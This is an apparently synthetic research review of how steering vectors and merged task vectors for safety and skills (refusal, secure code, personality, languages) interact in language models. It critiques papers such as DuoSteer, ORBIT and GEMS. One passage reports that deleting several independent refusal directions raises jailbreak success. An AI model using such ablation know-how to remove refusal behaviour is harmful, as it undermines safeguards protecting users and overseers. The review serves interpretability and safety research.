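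Sharma and colleagues found that deleting directions tended to have larger effects when those directions lay close to the ones that track the model's final choice between refusing and complying. This is somewhat unsurprising given their design. They removed the decision-related directions before measuring overlap but left them in what they deleted, so the overlap score did not include part of what caused the side effects.

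### Perpendicular at one layer only

If a safety vector is exactly perpendicular to a skill vector, adding one doesn't change the activation's component along the other at that layer. But the next layer can map them to vectors that are no longer perpendicular, even if that layer is linear. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. A layer that doubles the first coordinate turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

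In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that two refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B affected each other even though they were perpendicular. One was the usual mean-difference vector. The other was a vector trained to control refusal while staying perpendicular to the first. The researchers deleted each direction in turn from the residual stream and tracked the other on 128 harmful instructions. In the later layers, deleting either direction reduced how strongly the other appeared.

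Wollschläger and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if deleting either one leaves the activation's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. By penalising such changes during training, they found several refusal directions that nearly met the standard. The attack success rate rose as they deleted more of these directions together, and with four or more it exceeded the rate from deleting the mean-difference vector. This result also supports the idea that removing one refusal component from a steering vector leaves others in place.

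Representational independence concerns only activations. All these directions affect refusal, so their effects combine in the model's output even if none of them changes the others in earlier layers. The team also penalised changes only at the last token of the prompt, and tested deleting directions but not adding them. Still, their method would be a better check for interference between a safety vector and a skill vector than a single cosine, because it follows both through the rest of the model.

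### Making personality vectors perpendicular

If overlap caused side effects, making vectors perpendicular should reduce them. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this with vectors for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They steered each trait up and down, and a judge model rated all five traits from 1 to 5, so the ratings for steering up and down can differ by at most 4. The table averages their results over the five traits, ignoring the sign of the side effects.

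| Model | Vectors | Change in the intended trait | Largest change in another trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Perpendicular | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Ministral 8B | Original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Ministral 8B | Perpendicular | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The side effects shrank by 7% in one model and 15% in the other, and stayed about as large as the intended effects. The steering was very strong, though, with changes of 3 points out of a possible 4, and the effects of weaker steering might have been easier to separate. Some of the side effects may also come from the traits themselves, because a judge will probably rate an anxious, irritable character as less agreeable however the model came to write it.

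Bhandari and colleagues also report less fluent text with the modified vectors, but they took the fluency scores for the original vectors from an earlier paper, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025). That paper found that making all the trait vectors perpendicular substantially weakened steering, so it separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. Bhandari and colleagues found little loss of strength on average, so the weakening seems to depend on the method.

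*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* (2025) reports that removing the overlap between vectors had a negligible effect on behaviour across three model families. The vectors for two established personality frameworks were already nearly perpendicular, so the procedure could have changed them very little. An ad hoc collection of traits is more informative because its vectors did overlap substantially.

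### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors for writing code

The most extreme example comes from an informal 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model whose activations have 2,048 dimensions. The experimenter started with a vector that made the model answer in Python. When asked how to build a bomb, the steered model wrote a class called "Bomb". He then trained more vectors to produce the same activations as the first one eight layers later, requiring each to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of them made the model write code.

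The new vectors were much longer than the original, about 20 units against 7, and didn't produce code when the experimenter shortened them to 7. The average of the first 20 didn't produce code either, which seemed to rule out a shared code direction. A reader pointed out that averaging 20 perpendicular vectors of equal length divides the length by √20, about 4.5, so the average was too short to work. When the experimenter lengthened the averages, the model wrote code again.

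That revived the simplest explanation in the comments, that every vector contains a little of one true code direction. The squared cosines between perpendicular vectors and any single direction add up to at most 1, so 800 vectors can't all have a cosine above 1/√800, or 0.035, with the code direction. A vector of length 20 with that cosine gives a push of 0.7 along the code direction. The original vector, at length 7, would need a cosine of only 0.1 to match it.

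This account is easy to test with random vectors. In 2,048 dimensions, about one random direction in 18 has a cosine of at least 0.035 with any given direction. If such a small overlap is enough to make the model write code, at least one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should do so too. That result would be surprising, and if it didn't occur, the explanation would have to be less linear.

Another reader suggested that each vector might promote a different token that often appears in code, after which the model would continue writing a program. This would explain how so many different directions lead to one behaviour, and it resembles the mathematics vector that worked largely by making answers begin with "To". Others proposed that the model stores common features redundantly, or that the vectors are no longer perpendicular in any useful sense after normalisation. The experimenter also considered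 that vectors this long might be inputs that never occur in ordinary use.

The angle between a coding vector and a safety vector would depend on which coding vector one chose, just as it would with the eight perpendicular science vectors that Cai and colleagues trained.

### Following a vector through later layers

Ong and colleagues built a predictor that takes some of this into account. They used unsteered text to learn a mapping from activations at the steering layer to activations four or five layers later. They then passed each steering vector through this mapping and used linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) to estimate which behaviours it would strengthen or weaken. The method correctly predicted the sign of 68% to 78% of the side effects it flagged.

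Unlike a cosine, this forecast treats the steered behaviour and the measured one differently, so it can predict effects that run in opposite directions. It also requires only a probe for the measured behaviour, not a steering vector. An operator could in principle train a probe for refusal and test a new mathematics vector against it before doing any steering. But the forecast handles one vector at a time, and predicting an interaction would require knowing how one vector changes the effect of the other.

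## Experiments that add a safety direction and a skill direction together

*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) reports the most direct test of a safety vector together with a skill vector. Yan and Yao used a security vector and a correctness vector to steer Llama 3.1 8B to write code that has fewer security holes and still works. Adding both vectors gave better results than the security vector alone on four of five kinds of vulnerability, and the same result on the fifth. But they didn't test the correctness vector alone, so their results aren't enough to compute the interaction.

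### A security vector and a correctness vector

Yan and Yao's DuoSteer adds a safety vector and a second vector meant to improve the skill. Both are mean-difference vectors, and each kind of vulnerability has its own pair. Projection methods, by contrast, try to protect a skill that the model already has.

To build the security vector, the researchers gave the model ordinary coding tasks and sampled ten answers to each. CodeQL, a program that scans code for known weaknesses, labelled the answers safe or vulnerable. The researchers then paired safe and vulnerable answers to the same prompt and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. Because both answers in a pair share a prompt, differences in the wording of requests can't affect the vector.

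Too few of the safe answers were also correct, so Yan and Yao generated new examples for the correctness vector by steering the model with the security vector. They kept the answers that CodeQL passed and paired correct ones with incorrect ones, which gave about 400 pairs for each kind of vulnerability. Both answers in a pair are safe, so the difference between them should reflect correctness alone. But this method also fits the correctness vector to the mistakes that the model makes under security steering. The vector may partly correct errors that the security vector causes, and it might do much less for an unsteered model.

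### Choosing where to add them

DuoSteer adds its vectors at attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. Each produces a vector of 128 numbers, which the layer then maps into the residual stream.

To find the heads that matter for security, Yan and Yao fed the model a safe and a vulnerable answer to the same task and computed

margin = log-probability of the safe answer − log-probability of the vulnerable answer,

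with each log-probability averaged over the tokens. They then set one head's output to zero and computed the margin again. If it fell, the head had been favouring safe code. They ran this knockout on the 256 heads whose outputs best allowed a linear classifier to separate safe from vulnerable code. A head's rank by classifier accuracy said almost nothing about its effect in the knockout, with a rank correlation of at most 0.07 in size. A second ranking, for correctness, supplied the heads for the correctness vector.

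At each chosen head, the output z becomes

z′ = z + αₛvₛ/σ + α꜀v꜀/σ

where vₛ and v꜀ are the security and correctness vectors, αₛ and α꜀ are their strengths, and σ is the normal spread of each number in z. The security term applies only at security heads and the correctness term only at correctness heads.

The two sets of chosen heads mostly differed, sharing 4 of 32 heads for path traversal, 10 of 32 for cross-site scripting, 2 of 32 for certificate checks, 16 of 64 for code injection and 25 of 64 for unsafe deserialization. Yan and Yao take this as a sign that different heads drive security and correctness, so they use two vectors. But randomly chosen sets would also overlap little. If both rankings covered the same 256 heads, two random sets of 32 would share 4 on average, and two random sets of 64 would share 16. The actual overlaps match or exceed these averages in four of the five cases.

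Applying the vectors at different heads also keeps them separate only briefly, because every head writes to the same residual stream and later layers read the sum.

### Results for five kinds of vulnerability

The evaluation used 70 coding tasks for path traversal and 51 for each of the other vulnerabilities. CodeQL measured the vulnerability rate V. GPT-4.1 determined the correctness rate C by judging, without considering security, whether the code did what the task asked. Both rates are percentages.

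| Vulnerability | V, no steering | V, security vector | V, both vectors | C, no steering | C, security vector | C, both vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (access to files outside the intended folder) | 32.9 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 61.4 |
| Cross-site scripting (hostile scripts in a web page) | 54.9 | 17.6 | 3.9 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 82.3 |
| Code injection (running user input as code) | 51.0 | 33.3 | 37.2 | 25.5 | 9.8 | 27.5 |
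| Certificate checks (failing to verify a server's identity) | 5.9 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| Unsafe deserialization (loading data that can run hidden code) | 64.7 | 19.6 | 0.0 | 58.8 | 54.9 | 94.1 |

In every row except code injection, the researchers applied the security vector at the same strength and to the same number of heads with and without the correctness vector, so those rows show the effect of adding the correctness vector. For code injection, they also changed the security vector's settings, so the two vectors' contributions can't be separated.

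The two vectors worked well together on unsafe deserialization. The security vector alone cut the number of vulnerable programs from 33 to 10 out of 51, but it also lowered the number of correct ones from 30 to 28. Adding the correctness vector removed the last 10 vulnerable programs and raised the number of correct ones to 48. With cross-site scripting, adding the correctness vector also made the code safer and slightly more correct.

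On path traversal, the model did better without steering. The security vector eliminated 13 correct programs out of 70 and only 4 vulnerable ones. Adding the correctness vector restored 5 of the 13 correct programs, but also 2 of the vulnerable ones.

Across the five rows of the paper's table, using both vectors lowered vulnerability by 26.1 points on average (the abstract gives 26.9, which doesn't match). Deserialization and cross-site scripting account for nearly all of the drop. Correctness rose by 7.5 points on average but fell for two of the five vulnerabilities.

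### What the joint score measures

Yan and Yao summarise each result as C(1 − V), the correctness rate times the share of programs without a detected vulnerability. For deserialization, the unsteered model scores 0.588 × 0.353 = 20.8%. Adding the security vector raises this to 0.549 × 0.804 = 44.1%, and adding both vectors raises it to 0.941 × 1 = 94.1%. For path traversal, the unsteered model scores 48.9%, compared with 39.6% with the security vector and 43.0% with both.

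This product can differ from the share of programs that are both safe and correct. Suppose half of a model's programs are safe and half are correct. The product is 25%, but the true share is 50% if all the safe programs are correct and zero if none of them are. The table gives the limits that the separate rates set on the true share.

| Vulnerability | Condition | Joint score | Possible share both safe and correct |
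|---|---|---|---|
| Deserialization | No steering | 20.8 | 0–35.3 |
| Deserialization | Security vector | 44.1 | 35.3–54.9 |
| Deserialization | Both vectors | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Path traversal | No steering | 48.9 | 40.0–67.1 |
| Path traversal | Security vector | 39.6 | 27.1–54.3 |
| Path traversal | Both vectors | 43.0 | 31.4–61.4 |

For deserialization, using both vectors does best however the programs overlap, so the flaw in the score doesn't affect that result. For path traversal, the ranges overlap so much that the true order could be different. Yan and Yao had labels for every program, so they could have directly counted the ones that were both safe and correct.

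### Tuning, sampling and unit tests

The headline results use the settings that scored best on the evaluation tasks themselves, which inflates the scores of any method with several strengths to adjust. Yan and Yao therefore also chose settings using 100 separate pairs for each vulnerability. With those settings, DuoSteer scored 94.1 on deserialization, 75.9 on cross-site scripting, 49.8 on certificate checks, 13.4 on code injection and 42.0 on path traversal. It beat the unsteered model on all but path traversal, though by less than a point on code injection.

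These scores also beat the security vector alone on every vulnerability except certificate checks, even though the security vector kept the settings tuned on the evaluation tasks. That is good evidence that adding the second vector helps, but the security vector alone might have scored higher with other settings. On path traversal and code injection, it scored well below the unsteered model, and weaker steering should have narrowed that gap. Choosing heads by classifier accuracy also gave better single-vector scores in some cases, including 54.0 on deserialization and 50.6 on path traversal.

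With so few tasks, only the large gains are reliable. When the researchers resampled the tasks 10,000 times, the 95% interval for DuoSteer's gain over the unsteered model was 62 to 83 points for deserialization and 25 to 52 points for cross-site scripting. The other three intervals included zero.

The deserialization score also depends on how the model picks each token. In the main results, it always chose the most likely one. With random sampling, DuoSteer's score fell from 94.1 to 39.6. The unsteered score also fell, from 20.8 to 9.7, so the vectors still helped, but the problem looks much further from solved.

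Unit tests, which run the code and check its output, support the judge's verdicts. For deserialization, the share of programs that passed rose from 62.7% without steering to 88.2% with both vectors. For cross-site scripting, the code was safer but the share fell from 86.3% to 78.4%, even though one of the vectors was meant to improve correctness.

### The missing condition

The four-condition test needs a run with the correctness vector alone, and neither the main results nor the appendices include one. Still, a rate can't exceed 100%, and this limits how bad the interaction could have been. Let x be the correctness rate for deserialization with only the correctness vector. The interaction is

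94.1 − 54.9 − x + 58.8 = 98.0 − x,

which can't be lower than −2 points. So the security vector can't have taken away much of the correctness vector's benefit in this test. The same sum for cross-site scripting gives 94.1 − x, or −5.9 at worst.

The interaction could be negative in the other cases. For path traversal, it is 80.0 − x, which could be as low as −20. For certificate checks, it is 41.2 − x, and 41.2 is also the unsteered score. The correctness vector added nothing on top of the security vector there, so the interaction is negative if the correctness vector alone raises correctness at all.

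The appendices report one experiment with all four conditions, but it combines DuoSteer with a written warning that lists pitfalls to avoid. On the deserialization tasks, correctness was 58.8% with neither, 15.7% with the warning alone, 94.1% with the vectors alone, and about 54% with both (inferred from the joint score and vulnerability rate). If the separate effects added, correctness with both would be 51%. The interaction is therefore about +3 percentage points, far less than its standard error of roughly 12.

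Adding the warning to DuoSteer cut the joint score from 94.1 to 52.6. The warning lowers correctness by about 40 points with or without the vectors, so the loss is a side effect of the warning, not a clash between the two defences. The warning shifted activations almost perpendicular to the security vector, with an absolute cosine below 0.02 at the most important head, so the angle did not indicate the loss.

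### One combined vector did worse

Yan and Yao also tried a single vector, computed from the difference between safe, correct programs and vulnerable, incorrect ones. It scored 38.0 on deserialization against DuoSteer's 94.1, and also did worse on the other four vulnerabilities. For path traversal, code injection and certificate checks, it made the code more vulnerable than it was without steering. At steering strengths above 3, the model produced empty strings, repeated tokens or text that wasn't code.

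If security and correctness each shift the activations by a fixed amount, this combined vector is roughly the sum of the two separate ones. Its failure would then come from having to use the same strength and the same heads for both properties. The experiment doesn't show which of these two restrictions matters more. One could test this by applying both DuoSteer vectors at the same heads with separate strengths.

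### Replication on Qwen

The researchers repeated the whole procedure on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model specialised in programming, and again tuned the settings on the evaluation tasks. The table gives the joint scores.

| Vulnerability | No steering | Security vector | Both vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 52.0 | 53.1 | 58.4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 62.6 | 82.3 | 82.7 |
| Code injection | 22.5 | 31.4 | 36.3 |
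| Certificate checks | 58.3 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| Deserialization | 29.2 | 32.3 | 43.2 |

Using both vectors gave the best score every time, but the correctness vector contributed much less than it had in Llama. It added about 11 points on deserialization, compared with 50 there, and almost nothing on cross-site scripting. DuoSteer also had more settings to tune than the security vector alone, and the extra tuning could by itself produce gains this small. The replication supports the claim that the two vectors can work together, but it did not reproduce the size of the effect in Llama.

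### Small cosines and an explanation that doesn't fit

At the chosen security heads in Llama, the average cosine between the two vectors was −0.20 for path traversal, −0.12 for cross-site scripting, −0.04 for deserialization, +0.14 for certificate checks and +0.15 for code injection. Over all 1,024 heads, the averages ranged from −0.16 to +0.08. The vectors are close to perpendicular, but not exactly. Random directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.09 in absolute value, but because their signs vary, the average over 32 heads would be nearer 0.02.

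Yan and Yao use these cosines to explain why the correctness vector sometimes made code safer. They suggest that when the two vectors are perpendicular or slightly opposed, the correctness vector has a small component towards security. This explanation gets the sign wrong, because a slightly opposed vector has a small component away from security. Cross-site scripting vulnerabilities fell from 17.6% to 3.9% when the correctness vector was added, even though its cosine to the security vector was −0.12.

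A simpler explanation is that the correctness vector lowers the rate by itself, as a first-order side effect, which it could do without pointing along the security vector. An interaction between the two vectors could also have lowered the rate. Running the correctness vector alone would help distinguish these explanations, because a first-order effect would appear without the security vector and an interaction would not.

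DuoSteer is also limited as evidence about safety in general, because its safety vectors concern insecure code rather than refusal, and each pair was tested on the vulnerability it was built for. An operator who doesn't know which weakness a program is likely to have would need several pairs at once, and no experiment here has tested that.

### Summed vectors often lose their effects

Other experiments combine vectors for tone, personality or language. They show what happens when several vectors steer the same model at once, although none of them pairs a safety vector with a skill vector.

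Early results were poor. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) built CAA vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat: short-sightedness, wealth seeking, sycophancy, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. They merged all five into one vector by summing or averaging, with or without weights, then added or subtracted the result, testing eight combinations in total. Only short-sightedness still changed substantially in the intended direction.

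Adding each vector at its own layer, from 11 to 15, worked better. Short-sightedness and wealth seeking changed about as much as when each was steered separately. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded weakly and erratically. Sycophancy didn't respond, but it hadn't responded to its own vector alone either. Next-token accuracy fell by only a couple of points at a steering strength of 1.

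Part of the improvement may have come from the steering strengths rather than from putting the vectors in different layers. The strengths differed between the two experiments, and averaging five vectors cuts each one to a fifth of its length. Vectors added in different layers also still add up, because one added at layer 11 is still in the residual stream at layer 15.

In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure of summed vectors to their unequal lengths and the angles between them. At one layer of Llama 3.2 3B, the longest of their trait vectors was 2.8 times as long as the shortest, so it would dominate a plain sum. Some vectors also partly opposed each other. Those for a concise tone and an expert tone had a cosine of −0.45, so adding them at equal length moves the model's activations only 55% as far in each direction as adding one vector alone.

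Their method, also called ORBIT, rotates part of each activation instead of simply adding the directions together. It finds the small subspace that contains all the chosen traits and splits each activation into a part inside that subspace and a part outside it. It then turns the inside part towards whichever traits the current token lacks, without changing its length, and leaves the outside part alone. An optional push strengthens traits that were weak to begin with.

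The table shows the share of targeted traits that improved in Llama 3.2 3B, for traits that included deception, empathy and sycophancy.

| Traits steered at once | Summed vectors | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 100% |
| 2 | 42% | 81% |
| 3 | 29% | 70% |

The fall in the middle column is a problem for an operator, but it doesn't isolate the effect of interaction between the vectors. Ghasemi and colleagues chose a new strength for each combination, the largest that kept the text coherent, so each vector may have been weaker when more were combined.

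*Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called MAT-Steer, which trains a gate for each vector to set how much of that vector to add at each token. Training also rewards gates that stay mostly closed and vectors that are close to perpendicular. When steering for truthfulness, low toxicity and low bias together, MAT-Steer was on average 3% more accurate than competing methods on three question-answering tests. On written answers, where the goals included helpfulness and correctness, a judge preferred MAT-Steer to the best rival steering method 55.8% of the time.

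A steering method can outperform another and still fail to improve the model. When Ghasemi and colleagues used MAT-Steer to steer Llama 3 8B for helpfulness, coherence and brevity, helpfulness fell from 3.47 to 3.23 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their own method, ORBIT, left it at 3.47. This doesn't refute the original MAT-Steer result, because they were comparing it with their own method and steering for different goals. But it does suggest that trained gates and nearly perpendicular vectors don't guarantee that directions will combine well.

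### Summed vectors can also destroy skill

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) report the clearest sign of a harmful interaction in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*. They combined a vector for the language of the answer with one for a behaviour such as formality, refusal or toxicity, and in some tests added a third vector. They compared constant vectors, added at every layer, with gated vectors, whose strength depends on the current activation. When they combined gated vectors, they retrained the gates together. The table gives average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning in two Llama models.

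| Number of vectors | Constant strength | Gated strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 68.1 |
| 2 | 41.6 | 63.9 |
| 3 | 39.2 | 61.2 |

Adding one constant vector lowered scores by 8.4 points on average. Adding two lowered them by 29 points, compared with about 17 if the losses simply added up. The comparison is rough because the single-vector average combines language and behaviour vectors, which may lower scores by different amounts. But the gap is large, and it fits the theory that interactions grow quickly under strong steering. The third vector seems to do little harm only because scores were already close to the 31 or so expected from random guessing.

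The gated vectors lost far less and also steered better. On a score that combines the intended behaviour, the intended language and relevance to the question, jointly trained gates reached 82.5 across nine models, and separately trained gates reached 64.8. Summed constant vectors reached 49.6 and ORBIT 48.2, so ORBIT's advantage over summed vectors disappeared in this setting. The gap between separate and joint training suggests that a gate tuned for one vector can respond wrongly to an activation that another vector has already changed. An operator who tunes a safety vector and a skill vector separately could face the same problem.

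In *GEMS*, Deng (2026) added vectors for empathy, accountability and minimalism to Qwen3.5-4B across 12 consecutive layers and tested the model on 50 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. It solved 92% without steering and 4% with the three vectors added together. With Deng's own method, also called GEMS, it solved 98%, which is only three more problems than it solved without steering.

Deng attributes the collapse to two causes. First, the repeated additions made the residual stream up to 3.4 times its normal length. Second, the directions interfered with each other. At the last layer, the activation's cosine with each vector was about 0.65 when Deng added that vector alone, but about 0.4 when Deng added all three.

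The second explanation is hard to accept. The three vectors were very similar, with cosines of 0.74 to 0.87. If three vectors have equal length and pairwise cosines of 0.8, their sum has a cosine of 0.93 with each of them, so by geometry alone, adding them should cause almost no loss. Deng also took these measurements at a strength that had already ruined the model's text prediction, and the later layers of a broken model could distort the directions in many ways.

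GEMS makes the vectors perpendicular to each other, keeps the length of the steered activation fixed, and steers only the output of each attention block before it joins the residual stream. Without the perpendicular step, the model still solved 92% of the problems. When Deng kept the other constraints but steered the output of the whole layer, accuracy fell to 4%. Deng concludes that steering there corrupts the model's factual knowledge. The steering may also have been too strong, because GEMS sets its strength as a fraction of the length of the activation it steers, and a whole layer's output is usually much longer than an attention block's.

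No test removed only the length constraint, so its importance is uncertain. Deng also didn't test a single vector with plain addition on GSM8K. One vector repeated over 12 layers might have caused the same collapse, in which case the 4% would not be evidence about combining vectors. The GEMS push was also small, at its peak about 15% as long as the attention output. The model could still do the mathematics, but Deng didn't measure whether those answers showed more empathy or accountability.

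### Searching for a mixture

An operator could also let an algorithm choose the strengths. Han and colleagues do this in Steer2Adapt, the method that raised a coding score by mixing personality vectors. It searches for a good mixture on 12 examples, rewarding mixtures that correct wrong answers and heavily penalising those that make right answers wrong. But it works within one domain at a time, so it never searches for a mixture that has to work for both reasoning and safety tasks. For reasoning tasks it mixes personality vectors, and for safety tasks it mixes vectors for fairness, sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and lawfulness.

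Two of its control experiments nearly address the question. When Han and colleagues steered reasoning tasks with only the safety vectors, performance dropped sharply on all of them. The search caused part of this failure, since it could have left the model unchanged by setting every strength to zero but chose mixtures that suited 12 examples and hurt the rest. When they added a few unrelated vectors, including safety ones, to the personality set, reasoning scores barely changed. The search could have given the safety vectors almost no weight, so this result doesn't show that they were harmless.

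Even within safety, the search found an unexpected mixture for reducing bias, which relied most on honesty and turned fairness down. The mixtures also lowered accuracy outside their own tasks. On tests of English grammar, it fell by an average of 2.0 points with the reasoning mixtures and 2.8 with the safety ones.

One could easily adapt the search to the joint problem by scoring each mixture on both coding tasks and harmful requests, and penalising any loss on either. The adapted search would need far more than 12 examples, and a separate set of harmless requests to measure false refusals.

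## Evidence from merging the weights of safety-trained and skill-trained models

The DuoSteer experiments did not include a test of the correctness vector alone, so they could not measure an interaction. Researchers who merge fine-tuned models can measure interactions more easily because they already have each model to test separately. Results from merging apply only partly to steering, since changing a model's weights differs from adding a constant vector to its activations.

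### Task vectors and their addition

A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights of the base model it came from. In 2023, Ilharco and colleagues showed that adding task vectors to the base model often combines what they learned, a method they named task arithmetic. With base weights θ₀ and task vectors Δ_A and Δ_B, the merged model has the weights

θ = θ₀ + αΔ_A + βΔ_B.

The merging formula looks just like the one for steering with two vectors, and merging needs no further training. Task vectors can also be subtracted, but the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that subtracting an alignment task vector from a safety-tuned model can undo its alignment.

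Two other groups tried to explain in 2023 why adding task vectors sometimes fails. Yadav and colleagues studied sign conflict, where one task vector raises a weight and another lowers it, so the changes partly cancel. Their method, TIES, sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero. Then, for each weight, it picks the sign with the larger total and averages only the changes with that sign. For changes of +3, +1 and −2, plain averaging gives 0.67 and TIES gives 2.

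Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard proposed weight disentanglement, a property that task vectors have if each one changes the model's output only on its own task's inputs. Such vectors can't interfere, because at most one changes the output on any given prompt. But the definition assumes that tasks have separate inputs, and a request to write malware belongs to both coding and safety.

Newer methods have not clearly replaced task arithmetic, which is plain addition. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that task arithmetic improved steadily as more fine-tuned models were merged, while TIES stayed close to the base model. With four or more models, task arithmetic beat the best single model in three of four model families. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) found that TIES did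 better when merging the mathematics and coding versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Each version scored above 80% on GSM8K, but their merge scored 22.0% with task arithmetic and 67.2% with TIES. A likely reason for the different result is that these two models had trained for much longer and moved further from their common base.

### How a task vector differs from a steering vector

A linear layer turns its input z into Wz + b, where W is a weight matrix and b is the bias, a constant. Adding a steering vector v, scaled by α, to the layer's output at every token is the same as adding αv to b, so *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats steering as a special case of changing the weights. However, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) shows that a bias inside a block, before a nonlinear function, receives different gradients during training than a vector added to the residual stream does.

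Most fine-tuning also changes W. A change ΔW adds ΔWz to the layer's output, and ΔWz varies with the token and prompt. In the simplest case, ΔW = baᵀ, where b now stands for a fixed direction. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) points out that this change adds b with strength a·z, so it acts like a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, trains a small number of such terms for each weight matrix.

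Because of this dependence on the input, task vectors can interact even in a network with no nonlinear steps. Suppose that one task vector changes the first of two linear layers by A and another changes the second by B. The merged network computes

(W₂ + B)(W₁ + A)x = W₂W₁x + W₂Ax + BW₁x + BAx.

The last term, BAx, is the interaction, which arises because the second change acts on an activation that the first has already altered. For example, suppose x is 10 and each layer multiplies its input by 1. Raising only the first multiplier to 1.1 gives 11, and raising only the second to 1.2 gives 12. Raising both gives 13.2, which is 0.2 more than the additive prediction of 13. Adding constant vectors instead produces no interaction, so adding 1 after the first layer and 2 after the second gives exactly 13.

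Steering vectors therefore lack one source of interaction that task vectors have. Real models have nonlinear steps, which can create interactions in both cases.

### An additive prediction for merged models

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured these interactions for pairs of task vectors. They used LoRA to train separate versions of Qwen2.5 base models for mathematics, code, general instructions and safety, each on 3,000 examples with three random seeds. The safety examples came from a dataset of answers labelled for harm. For the main comparisons, they rescaled all the task vectors to the same length, so that longer vectors would not appear to interact more just because of their length. They merged the vectors in pairs at 36 combinations of strengths.

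Their additive prediction uses logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. For each prompt, they ran the base model, each single-task model and the merged model, and computed

predicted logits = logits with A + logits with B − logits of the base model.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the first has a probability of 50% in the base model, 80% with A and 60% with B. The odds are 1, 4 and 1.5, so the predicted odds for the merged model are 4 × 1.5 / 1 = 6, or a probability of 86%. Adding the changes in probability instead would give 90%, and could exceed 100% in other cases. Working with logits avoids the ceiling that distorted the refusal scores in Panickssery and colleagues' table.

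To compare the prediction with the merged model, the team used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. They calculated

- I, the divergence between the merged model and the additive prediction
- M, the divergence between the merged model and the base model
- R = I/M, the interaction ratio, after averaging I and M separately over prompts and strengths.

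If R is 0, the two task vectors combine exactly as predicted. But R has no sign, so a high value could mean either a helpful or a harmful interaction. R also covers only the first token of the answer.

The table gives R for two pairs of task vectors in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Prompts | Code + mathematics | Code + safety | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.5% | 8.5% | 6.0 |
| General instructions | 1.7% | 9.3% | 7.6 |
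| Safety | 4.2% | 6.2% | 2.0 |
| Mathematics | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.1 |

Code interacted more with safety than with mathematics, but only on some inputs. On mathematics problems, the code and safety merge showed nothing unusual.

For comparison, R was between 0.1% and 0.5% when the researchers paired a code vector with a random vector of the same length. R averaged 9.3% on code prompts when they paired two vectors trained on the same task with different seeds, though they had expected such pairs to combine almost additively. The result makes sense if the score changes nonlinearly along a direction, because two similar vectors push the model further along it.

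By that measure, code and safety behave almost like two versions of one task, possibly because much of the safety vector isn't about safety. The starting models had no chat training, so examples of safe answers would also have taught them to answer questions like an assistant. Comparing code plus safety with code plus general instructions, on the same prompts, would help to test this.

The difference between the two pairs also appeared in other models, with all three seeds agreeing each time.

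| Model | Difference on code prompts | Difference on instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, all weights trained | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 | 5.3 |

In the 7B model, a small difference of 2.0 points appeared on mathematics prompts as well.

### Eight predictions about new pairs

Before training task vectors for two new tasks, summarisation and translation, Zhu, Li and Cai recorded predictions of how these would combine with the original four. They expected each new task to interact strongly with safety and general instructions and weakly with mathematics, which gave four high-interaction pairs and two low-interaction pairs. They compared each high pair with each low pair, and in all eight comparisons the high pair interacted more strongly, averaged over six kinds of prompt.

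A score of eight out of eight is weaker evidence than it appears, because the comparisons share the same task vectors. The original tasks could be assigned to the predicted groups in only 12 ways, so even a perfect score has a p-value of 1/12, or 0.083. The predictions were right for every comparison on instruction, safety and summarisation prompts, but for only half on code prompts and three of eight on mathematics prompts.

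The cosine between task vectors, their sign conflicts and the overlap of their main directions all failed to predict which new pairs would interact, so these geometric measures were no more useful here than geometry was for steering vectors.

None of these tests measured refusals. They show that training on safety data and training on code interact in how they change what the model is likely to write next, but not that either one makes the other less effective.

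### Why a template can hide an interaction

The team had trained every task vector on prompts in the Alpaca template, a fixed wording that introduces an instruction and its response. On 60 public coding prompts without a template, the difference between the two pairs was 6.9 points. When they put the same prompts into the Alpaca template, the difference fell to 0.3. They expected a similar effect from another chat template, which they had not used in training, but the difference rose to 12.5.

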